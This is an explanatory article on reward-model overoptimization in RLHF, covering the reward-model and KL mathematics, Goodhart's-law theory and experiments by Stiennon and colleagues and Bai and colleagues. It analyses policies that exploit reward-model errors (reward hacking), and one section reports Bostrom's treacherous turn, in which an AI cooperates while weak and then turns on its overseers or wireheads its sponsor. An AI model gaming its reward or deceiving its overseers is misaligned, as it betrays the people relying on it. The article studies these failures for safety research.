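# Reward-model overoptimization measured against the predictions of Goodhart's law

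## How a language model is optimized against a learned reward

Reward-model overoptimization is a decline in the quality of a language model's answers that results from training it too hard on a learned measure of what people like. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers fit a second network, the reward model, to human judgments, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The score is a proxy for human approval, and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, predicts that the two will diverge. Since 2020, researchers have been measuring how far and how fast they do.

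The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's request, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimize the language model against that reward model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one of several stages in training a commercial model, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

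### From comparisons to a score

RLHF uses comparisons between pairs of answers because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. In an early example from OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the current model, earlier models and the person who wrote the post. They then asked paid labellers which of two summaries was better. The project took thousands of labeller hours and yielded 64,832 comparisons.

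A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Its builders replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, computed from the network's internal state at the last token of the answer. The resulting function r(x, y) takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score.

To connect scores with choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give its standard form: the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of one point wins 73% of the time and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting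 the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimize the pairwise logistic loss:

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]

In this formula x is the prompt, a is the answer the labeller preferred, b is the answer the labeller rejected, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over all comparisons in the data. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum being averaged if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit. Lambert notes that more than one pass over the data risks overfitting, so training commonly makes only one.

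The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would leave it unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The unit does have a meaning, because raising one summary's score by half a point multiplies the odds that it is preferred over another by e^0.5, or about 1.6.

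### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The language model being optimized is called the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Optimization starts from an initial policy π₀, usually a model already trained on human-written examples. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

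The usual algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable where the answer scored above that estimate and less probable where it scored below. It also limits the size of each update, because the scores belong to answers from a slightly older version of the policy and are a poor guide to a very different one. Stiennon and colleagues ran this loop for a million summaries per model, which took about 320 GPU-days for their larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters.

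Many small updates can still carry the policy a long way from its start. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The average is taken over answers drawn from the new policy π. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place, and describes a special case in which the new policy draws from the old one until an answer falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the old policy gave to that set. For example, accepting only the best 1% of answers gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

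Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximizes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where β sets the price of each nat. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was fitted. Small changes in β matter a good deal. In three of their runs against the same reward model, penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the penalty multiplied the divergence by five.

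The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has an exact formula, though training only approximates it. Each answer's initial probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. At β = 0.10, if one answer scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. A high enough score can therefore outweigh the penalty.

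In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the strength of the KL penalty and found no measurable gain in true quality at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. They cautioned that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

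### Best-of-n sampling

The other common way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not train the policy. It draws n answers to a prompt from the initial policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The selected answers follow a different distribution from single draws, so best-of-n defines a new policy, and its KL divergence from the initial policy has a simple formula.

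The derivation takes a few lines. Rank every answer that the initial policy could give by its score, and let u be the fraction of draws that an answer equals or beats. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). That density is also the ratio of new to old probability. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u, and under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n. This gives

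KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Once n is large, each doubling of the number of draws adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000, which yields about 4 nats more than n = 1,000 for sixty times as many draws. By the same formula, matching the 19 nats of the summarization policy with the weakest penalty would take about 485 million draws per prompt.

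KL divergence works well as a scale for a single method, but it can mislead when used to compare methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it that way. A PPO policy with a larger divergence than a best-of-n policy has not necessarily been optimized harder. When Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward, labellers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, even though the PPO policy lay farther from the starting point. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. Part of the reason may be that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the score, such as in its phrasing, and all such changes add to the divergence.

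Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although earlier work had used it as an equality. The derivation above treats u as continuous, which assumes that no answer comes up twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n is, selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

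The formula is close to exact when repeated answers are unlikely, or more precisely when n²δ is far below 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely single answer. This condition is easily met for n = 16 and paragraph-length answers. For n = 60,000, δ must be far below one in 3.6 billion, and a prompt with a short, obvious answer will not meet that condition. In such cases, a plot of best-of-n results shows the policy farther from its starting point than it is.

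### Why the score is only a proxy

The proxy reward is the score that a method maximizes. It differs from human approval in part because the reward model is trained on a finite set of comparisons, and more data narrows the gap only slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8%.

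The labels are noisy as well. On one closely studied set of comparisons, labellers in the same project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Some of the disagreement is not error. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, while the basic Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality.

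Optimization produces answers unlike those in the comparisons, which is the problem most relevant to overoptimization. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and badly wrong on unusual ones. Stiennon and colleagues tested for such errors by adding the question "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers are not asking for advice. Their smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the original summary above the altered one only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger model. But the larger model was biased towards length. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, this model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

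Errors like these do little harm while the policy rarely produces the answers that the reward model misjudges. Selecting answers by score increases the harm, because overrated answers score higher than their quality deserves and so are more common among the highest-scoring of a thousand samples than among all thousand. Reinforcement learning goes further by making the patterns behind high scores more frequent in the next batch, whether or not they have anything to do with quality.

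Accuracy figures alone are hard to interpret as evidence of this. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the policy before reinforcement learning, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the policy after it. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so much of the drop in the reward model's agreement may be because the later summaries were harder to tell apart.

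### Yardsticks for true quality

Overoptimization cannot be detected from the proxy reward alone, because optimization raises that reward directly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing and the run looks healthy while scores on other measures peak and then decline. Detecting the decline requires a second measurement that is not used in the optimization.

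Human judges are the most direct choice. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones and recorded how often the policy won. But human judgments are expensive. When the win rate is near 50%, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 independent judgments, and tracing a curve means repeating this at many levels of optimization. Gao and colleagues say this expense is why the effect, though often observed, had not been carefully measured.

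A faster option than human rating is to score the answers with a second, held-out reward model, which is trained on comparisons the first one did not use and never guides the optimization. It can rate thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a few. But two reward models built from the same base network, or from the same labellers' choices, may well make the same mistakes, and an answer that exploits a shared mistake will score well on both.

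Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as correct by definition. The scores from this gold reward model determined the winner in each comparison. The researchers fitted smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to those results, and then optimized a policy against a proxy. The gold model's score for the resulting answers is the gold reward, which requires only computation and so can be measured at as many points as needed.

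This design is less realistic than training on human labels. The gold model always labels its higher-scoring answer as better, so its labels have none of the random error found in human ones. The gold and proxy models also share the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which may make the gold model's preferences easier for a proxy to reproduce than people's. A fall in gold reward shows that the proxy has stopped tracking the gold model, but only human judges can determine whether people would also have liked the answers less.

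## What the Goodhart-based arguments predicted

Theorists had predicted how an imperfect measure would fail under strong selection well before anyone plotted gold reward against KL divergence. The oldest of these predictions comes from economics, in a 1975 paper on British monetary management. Charles Goodhart wrote there that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the sentence and adds that later writers have stretched it, perhaps to the point of ambiguity. Goodhart's version contains no quantities, and it doesn't specify how much pressure is too much or whether the thing people cared about gets worse or only becomes harder to measure.

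### The optimizer's curse

A more exact argument comes from decision analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. In its simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because the option picked usually has a positive error. That average rises to 1.54 with ten options and 3.24 with a thousand. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse. If everyone bids their honest estimate of the value of a $10 item, the winner has probably overestimated it.

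The chooser in this example is disappointed but no worse off, since every option was worth zero. When the options differ in true value, picking the one with the highest estimate usually helps, and the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their simulated figures for such cases, but this pattern still held.

Picking the option with the highest estimate can do worse than picking at random when some estimates are much noisier than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, with errors that have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the losing options about 90% of the time, so picking it loses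 about $17 on average, compared with $5 for picking at random.

Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate toward a prior expectation of what such options are worth, and moving noisier estimates further. In the ten-option example this would remove nearly all the harm, because the chooser would largely ignore the estimates with errors of $100. Yudkowsky answers that this depends on knowing how noisy each estimate is. If the chooser is wrong about which estimates are reliable, a wide enough search will find the options where that mistake is largest.

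### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combined the two ideas under the name Goodhart's Curse and applied them to AI. Let V be what people actually value and U the measure that a machine optimizes instead. Garrabrant's 2017 post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, that optimizing U "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". This can happen without any ill will in the machine. An option can have a high U because its V is high or because U overrates it, and selecting for high U favours both kinds of option. A wider search finds more of the overrated ones. A training method that follows the slope of U upward, without searching through a list of options, also follows any errors in U.

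Yudkowsky argues that a machine that treats U as an estimate and improves it as evidence comes in can still miss V. Learning closes the gap between U and T, the formal target that U estimates, but not the gap between T and V. In RLHF, more comparisons bring a reward model closer to the labellers' choices, but no number of comparisons will correct a mistake that the labellers share.

Yudkowsky also acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies, and he described a case in which optimizing U works well. In this case, V and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and U is their sum. The expected V of an option is then half its U. The best of 1,000 draws by U has an average U of 4.6 and an average V of 2.3, whereas choosing by V directly would give an average V of 3.2. More draws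 widen the average gap between U and V, but they also raise the average V, and picking the highest U remains the best available strategy. The general form of the curse therefore implies that a high score will be an overestimate, but predicting that the outcome gets worse requires a further assumption about the errors.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the possible assumptions into four variants. The normal example above is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. They call it the most fundamental variant and say no choice of measure can avoid it.

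Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model fitted to too narrow a range, such as a simple curve that omits terms that are negligible within that range but large outside it. Another is a change of regime. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, which changes the relationship between measured speed and damage.

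Garrabrant's earlier post gives an example of the extremal case. The proxy U and the true value V are correlated and normally distributed, but only points inside a large disk are possible. As the number of draws grows, the point with the highest U at first tends to have a higher V too. With enough draws, that point approaches the edge of the disk where U is greatest, and V falls back to its average, which is no lower than the expected value of an unselected draw.

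In causal Goodhart, acting on the world changes the relationship that made the measure useful. A planner who relies on a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many in one area that they slow the wind. Similarly, if longer summaries in the training data tend to be better because they cover more, a policy can pad its summaries to make them longer without adding coverage.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the payment. Reward-model overoptimization can happen without such an agent, since a policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates without having any aim of its own.

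### Features that the proxy leaves out

The best-known theorem on the subject, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), concerns a proxy that omits something people care about. In the paper's model, a person values every attribute of the world, but the machine's proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. If the proxy increases with each attribute it counts, the machine gains by taking resources from those the proxy omits. If the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

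Their example is a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually drops below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

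Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement, which the proxy measures, and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, which it doesn't. True utility, the total of all four, starts at 16. As resources move to revenue and engagement, it rises to 20, when every attribute stands at 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. This decline can look gradual or sudden depending on the graph's horizontal axis. Plotted against time, it is smooth for an optimizer that moves steadily along the resource limit. Plotted against the proxy, it is abrupt at the end, where true utility falls by almost 2 units as the proxy score rises by the last 1%, from 14.0 to 14.1.

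The loss in this version is mild because the floor is high. The theorem predicts an arbitrarily large loss under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for its loss to outweigh everything gained elsewhere.

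When the compactness condition holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. Each further unit of revenue adds less utility or uses up more resources, so the trade eventually becomes a bad one. If the person were always willing to exchange attributes one for one, and the resource limit allowed the same exchange, the condition would fail and the machine could trade forever without doing harm.

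Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the machine must hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitably chosen proxy tracks true utility exactly. Revising the proxy frequently also helps. If the machine wastes no resources, small changes that optimize a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most are certain to increase true utility, and a person can replace the proxy before the machine moves too far.

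Neither condition obviously holds for a language model trained against a reward model. The reward model takes the whole answer as input, so no feature of the text is strictly absent from the proxy, although a fact that labellers cannot check is nearly absent. A single bad summary can also do only limited harm. The theorem fits a powerful agent acting on the world much better than it fits a chatbot.

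### The five claims and who made them

These arguments contain five separate claims: the gap between proxy and true value widens, true value eventually starts to fall, the loss is severe, stronger optimizers do worse, and failure comes suddenly. An experiment can support one of them and count against another.

The prediction of a widening gap between proxy and goal has the firmest basis. Smith and Winkler derive it from selection alone, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that an inexact metric "necessarily leads to a divergence between the goal and the metric". Because almost any imperfect proxy will show a gap, finding one provides little evidence about the more alarming claims.

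The prediction that true value starts to fall depends on extremal or causal failure, unequal noise, or an omitted feature. Manheim and Garrabrant cautiously describe overoptimization as the point where further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", and a curve that only flattens would count as ineffective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict a fall under their conditions, and both their example and the disk suggest that true value improves first.

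Yudkowsky made the most sweeping claim of severe loss. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as writing that if one of several dimensions of human value is missing, "all value shatters", and that the value of a slightly altered definition of happiness "falls off rapidly". Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning as an extreme case of extremal Goodhart. In a vast space of possibilities, the correlation between the right goal and a slightly wrong one breaks down, so the optimum of the wrong goal is worth no more than a random point. For a language model, the equivalent would be answers no better than random text. Carlsmith adds that the argument is not airtight, because it still requires an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

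*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small proxy error does cause a severe loss. An agent passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can try again. Suppose the proxy wrongly adds a reward of M/20 for each step spent in the intermediate state. Because the wait after reaching the goal is so long, staying in the intermediate state earns a higher average reward than going on, so the best policy under the proxy stays there and never reaches the goal.

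Stronger optimizers were expected to do worse because they search more widely. Yudkowsky expected a more powerful AI to examine more options and find smaller loopholes. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise argue that Goodhart effects matter more when more optimization power is directed at the proxy. "Stronger" can mean either more optimization by the same system, such as a larger n in best-of-n sampling, or a more capable system given the same amount of training. The arguments mostly concern the first. Extending them to the second assumes that extra capability improves a system's ability to find errors in the proxy faster than its ability to do the task well.

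### Failure without warning

Much of this literature contains no curve, and the one that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell draw plateaus before it falls. The clearest prediction of an abrupt change comes from a different line of argument, about AI systems that gain new abilities. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a long record in which smarter systems prove safer, followed by a pivot point at which a strategy that had worked "suddenly starts to backfire". He calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while weak strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

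Bostrom describes a treacherous turn that does not start with deception, although most discussions of the idea concern deception. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, so its results improve as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes capable enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. This is an example of what Bostrom's book calls perverse instantiation, which Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide *Superintelligence 12* explains as doing what someone asked in an unforeseen and destructive way.

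Arbital's *Context disaster* turns the idea into a general argument. The article is undated, but it cites Bostrom's book, so it dates from 2014 or later. It sets the value of never running the AI at zero. The policy that maximizes U then has a positive expected V when the set of available policies is narrow, but a negative one when the set is wider. The article's example is an AI built to produce smiles, which at first can produce them only by pleasing its users but later can administer drugs or manufacture tiny smiling faces. The article treats deception as a separate route to the same outcome, which requires an AI that models its programmers and plans around them.

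The formal statement compares two sets of policies but doesn't cover the sets in between. Whether the change is sudden depends on how new policies become available. If a single discovery makes the destructive policy available, true value can drop in one step. If the new policies get gradually worse as the search widens, so will the results. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change of regime, the goal equals the measure plus one constant up to a threshold and plus another constant beyond it. If the second constant is lower, true value drops at the threshold and then starts rising again.

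An abrupt failure can also look gradual when results are averaged. In another example from Garrabrant's post, U is a random whole number from 0 to 1,000, and V equals U, except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. Best-of-n sampling on U then gives the following results.

| n | Chance of selecting U = 1,000 | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 499 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 900 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 939 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 895 |
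| 1,000 | 63% | 367 |

At large n, almost every individual result is either close to 999 or exactly zero, yet the average rises and declines smoothly. Average gold reward can therefore follow a smooth curve even when some prompts fail completely, so testing for such failures also requires looking at the spread of results.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a weaker claim about warning in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the breaking point "cannot be located ex ante", meaning before optimization reaches it. This claim is about whether the breaking point can be predicted, which is independent of how abrupt it is. They conclude that developers should limit the optimization of general-purpose AI. Based on mathematical results about the distribution of errors, they also consider it plausible that strong optimization leads to unbounded loss by default.

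### Does a trained model search for errors?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that the argument proves too much. He cares about his brother, but surely without perfectly representing his brother's values. If strong optimization ruined everything that an imperfect representation left out, a much more intelligent Turner would bring about a future his brother hated. Turner found this implausible and concluded that some step of the argument must be wrong or must not apply to people.

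He attributes the curse to a particular design, in which one part of a system searches for plans that another part, the grader, will rate highly. Such a system gains from every error in the grader, so it has an incentive to find those errors. An agent that simply values something does not. For example, a person who wants to do well at school does not look for ways to be fooled into thinking he has done well, and would avoid them if he noticed them.

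One possible answer is that people search too weakly for the curse to show. Turner replied that nobody had explained what "powerful search" means, or why advanced systems must do it. Critics discussing his essays gave a stronger answer, that his alternative moves the problem to an earlier stage. Someone has to instil the values using a training signal, and errors in that signal can shape what the agent comes to value. The agent would then avoid what it regards as errors, but the programmers might regard some of its sincere choices as exploiting a flaw.

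Best-of-n sampling fits the design that Turner criticizes, because it searches for whatever the grader rates highest. Reinforcement learning fits it less clearly. A trained policy does not use the reward model when it answers a user, and it may not seek high scores for their own sake, but training still favours the answers that the reward model overrates. Turner's objection therefore applies mainly to what a trained model will do when it later encounters new options, and much less to whether training it too hard against a flawed reward model will make its answers worse.

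## Summaries judged by people

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested whether training too hard against a flawed reward model makes answers worse, as judged by people. They used a dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts, many of which end with the writer's own short summary, marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Filtering left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The models were trained to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that would convey the post faithfully to someone who could not read it. They had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

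Human judgments of summaries can be unreliable. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the models learned to copy whole sentences from the text. Labellers rated the results highly, but the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting the labellers' simple rules of thumb. For the 2020 study, OpenAI therefore hired about 80 contractors and trained them closely. Before seeing the post and comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. Under this process, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, though agreement fell to about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs.

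Moderate optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. Labellers preferred the optimized 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred a larger optimized policy's summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for their greater length.

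### Optimizing past the peak

For the overoptimization test, the team used an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 of the eventual 64,832 comparisons. They used PPO to train several policies against it, each with a different KL penalty, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The team also used the reward model's scores to predict how often labellers would prefer the policy's summaries.

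Under light optimization, people liked the summaries more. As the penalty weakened, the human win rate fell below the prediction and then declined, although the average reward kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues describe the reward model as eventually anti-correlated with human preferences, meaning that policies with higher average scores produced summaries people liked less.

According to OpenAI's web post about the same work, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best samples had roughly the predicted reward of the 99th percentile of human-written summaries. This suggests that the peak came near the edge of the range those summaries cover, which fits extremal Goodhart, the breakdown of a relationship outside its usual range.

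KL divergence alone does not locate the peak, because the same distance can be safe or harmful depending on the reward model's training data at that distance. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which had the 61% win rate, was 18.0 nats from its starting point. The team had trained that policy's reward model on more than 17,000 additional comparisons. Over half of these included a summary from one of two policies optimized against the earlier reward model, to 9.4 and 19.0 nats.

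The test showed that human preference for the summaries eventually fell, but it shows much less about the shape of the decline. Each point on the curve needed its own training run and batch of paid comparisons, so there are few points, and the team fitted no equation to them. With so few policies between the starting point and 250 nats, a steady decline would look much like a sharp drop between two neighbouring policies.

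### What an overoptimized summary looks like

At 250 nats, the policy was very different from the initial policy. Over 48 tokens, that averages 5.2 nats per token, so the policy typically gave each token it sampled about 180 times the probability that the initial policy did. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10^109 draws to move as far.

In one post, an athletic 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics asked whether he was too old. An ordinary summary restates his question. The overoptimized one begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with an obscene plea to change "this" policy. The post doesn't mention a postponement or logistics.

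Other samples follow almost the same template. Someone "stubbornly" puts off or refuses something despite a "reasonable compromise offer???", this ends up "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the writer begs for help ("pls halp"). The template suits a collection dominated by relationship troubles, but the policy also applied it to everything else. The final reward model of the same size was biased towards added requests for advice, and the pleas may also reflect that bias.

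Stiennon and colleagues describe these summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but add that they still reflect the rough gist of the post. For example, the summary of a complaint about a broken fridge says that the landlord keeps putting off the repair, a detail that random text would not include. The loss of quality is severe, but not as severe as in the extreme prediction, which is that the optimum of a slightly wrong goal is worth no more than a random point.

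### Best-of-n and an older proxy

The team also ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats, with summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. They selected summaries by each of three reward models and by ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. Selection by ROUGE peaked sooner than selection by any of the reward models, reached a much lower rate of human preference, and deteriorated much faster.

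The decline is therefore not limited to learned rewards, and ROUGE, a fixed formula, was the more fragile proxy here. Its low agreement with labellers had been some warning of this. ROUGE agreed with them on about 57% of pairs from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50% of pairs from the policy trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance.

### Splitting the preference data

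Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a cheaper test than repeated human comparison in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study of chat assistants at Anthropic. They split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate reward model to each. They trained policies against one, the training reward model, and used the other, the test reward model, only for scoring. If a policy exploits errors specific to the training model's half of the data, its training score should diverge from its test score.

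Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a reward model with 52 billion parameters. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the training score was higher. The scores eventually diverged at every size, and they describe the loss of reliability as gradual.

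Larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimization. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter one. Some of this difference may be due to the data rather than model size, because nearly all the comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models, and small policies write differently. The team also cut some runs short after they became unstable.

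The split-data test supports the claim that the gap widens, but it does not alone show that true value starts to fall, since the test score can lag behind the training score while both are still rising. In a textbook, Lambert interprets the plot more strongly, as showing the point where gains on one reward model stop carrying over to the other. Like any check with a held-out reward model, the test also misses errors that both models share. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, who agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time and often preferred answers containing broken web links. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in the same way.

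### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

In the same runs, the reward rose almost in a straight line when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change to the policy. Suppose that training multiplies the initial probability of each answer y by 1 + εh(y), where h gives the direction of the change and averages zero under the initial policy, and ε gives its size. To leading order,

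KL = ½ ε² E[h²]  and  gain in reward = ε E[h·r]

where both averages are over answers from the initial policy. The KL divergence grows with the square of ε because it has its minimum, zero, at the starting point. The reward grows in proportion to ε, because nobody has yet optimized the initial policy for reward and so it is not at a peak. Doubling the change therefore doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence.

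The most efficient way to change the policy raises each answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. The gain is then s√(2·KL), where s is the standard deviation of the initial scores. For normally distributed scores, the best possible policy achieves this gain at any KL. If s is one point, a KL of 2 nats gives a gain of 2 points, 8 nats gives 4, and 18 nats gives 6. Bai and colleagues guessed that the straight line of reward against √KL might be an upper limit on the reward available at each KL.

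The relationship describes the proxy reward, so it can hold while true quality stalls or falls. It still gives a natural horizontal axis for plotting proxy reward and true quality, and it suggests that much of RLHF training stays in the region of small changes. The KL penalty can have contributed little to this, because its weight was only 0.001.

### What crowdworkers saw

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The policy improved significantly, but by less than its reward model had predicted. Part of the shortfall came from a difference in the data rather than from overoptimization. The predictions were based on single replies to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. Applying the reward model to those conversations removed a significant share of the discrepancy. Adding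 up differences in score may account for some of the rest. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, the scores imply that A beats C 98% of the time, but people's actual preferences may not add up this way.

In another human comparison, best-of-n selection with a 52-billion-parameter reward model kept improving as the number of draws rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. Sixty-four draws amount to only 3.2 nats, so this result is compatible with a peak at a larger number of draws.

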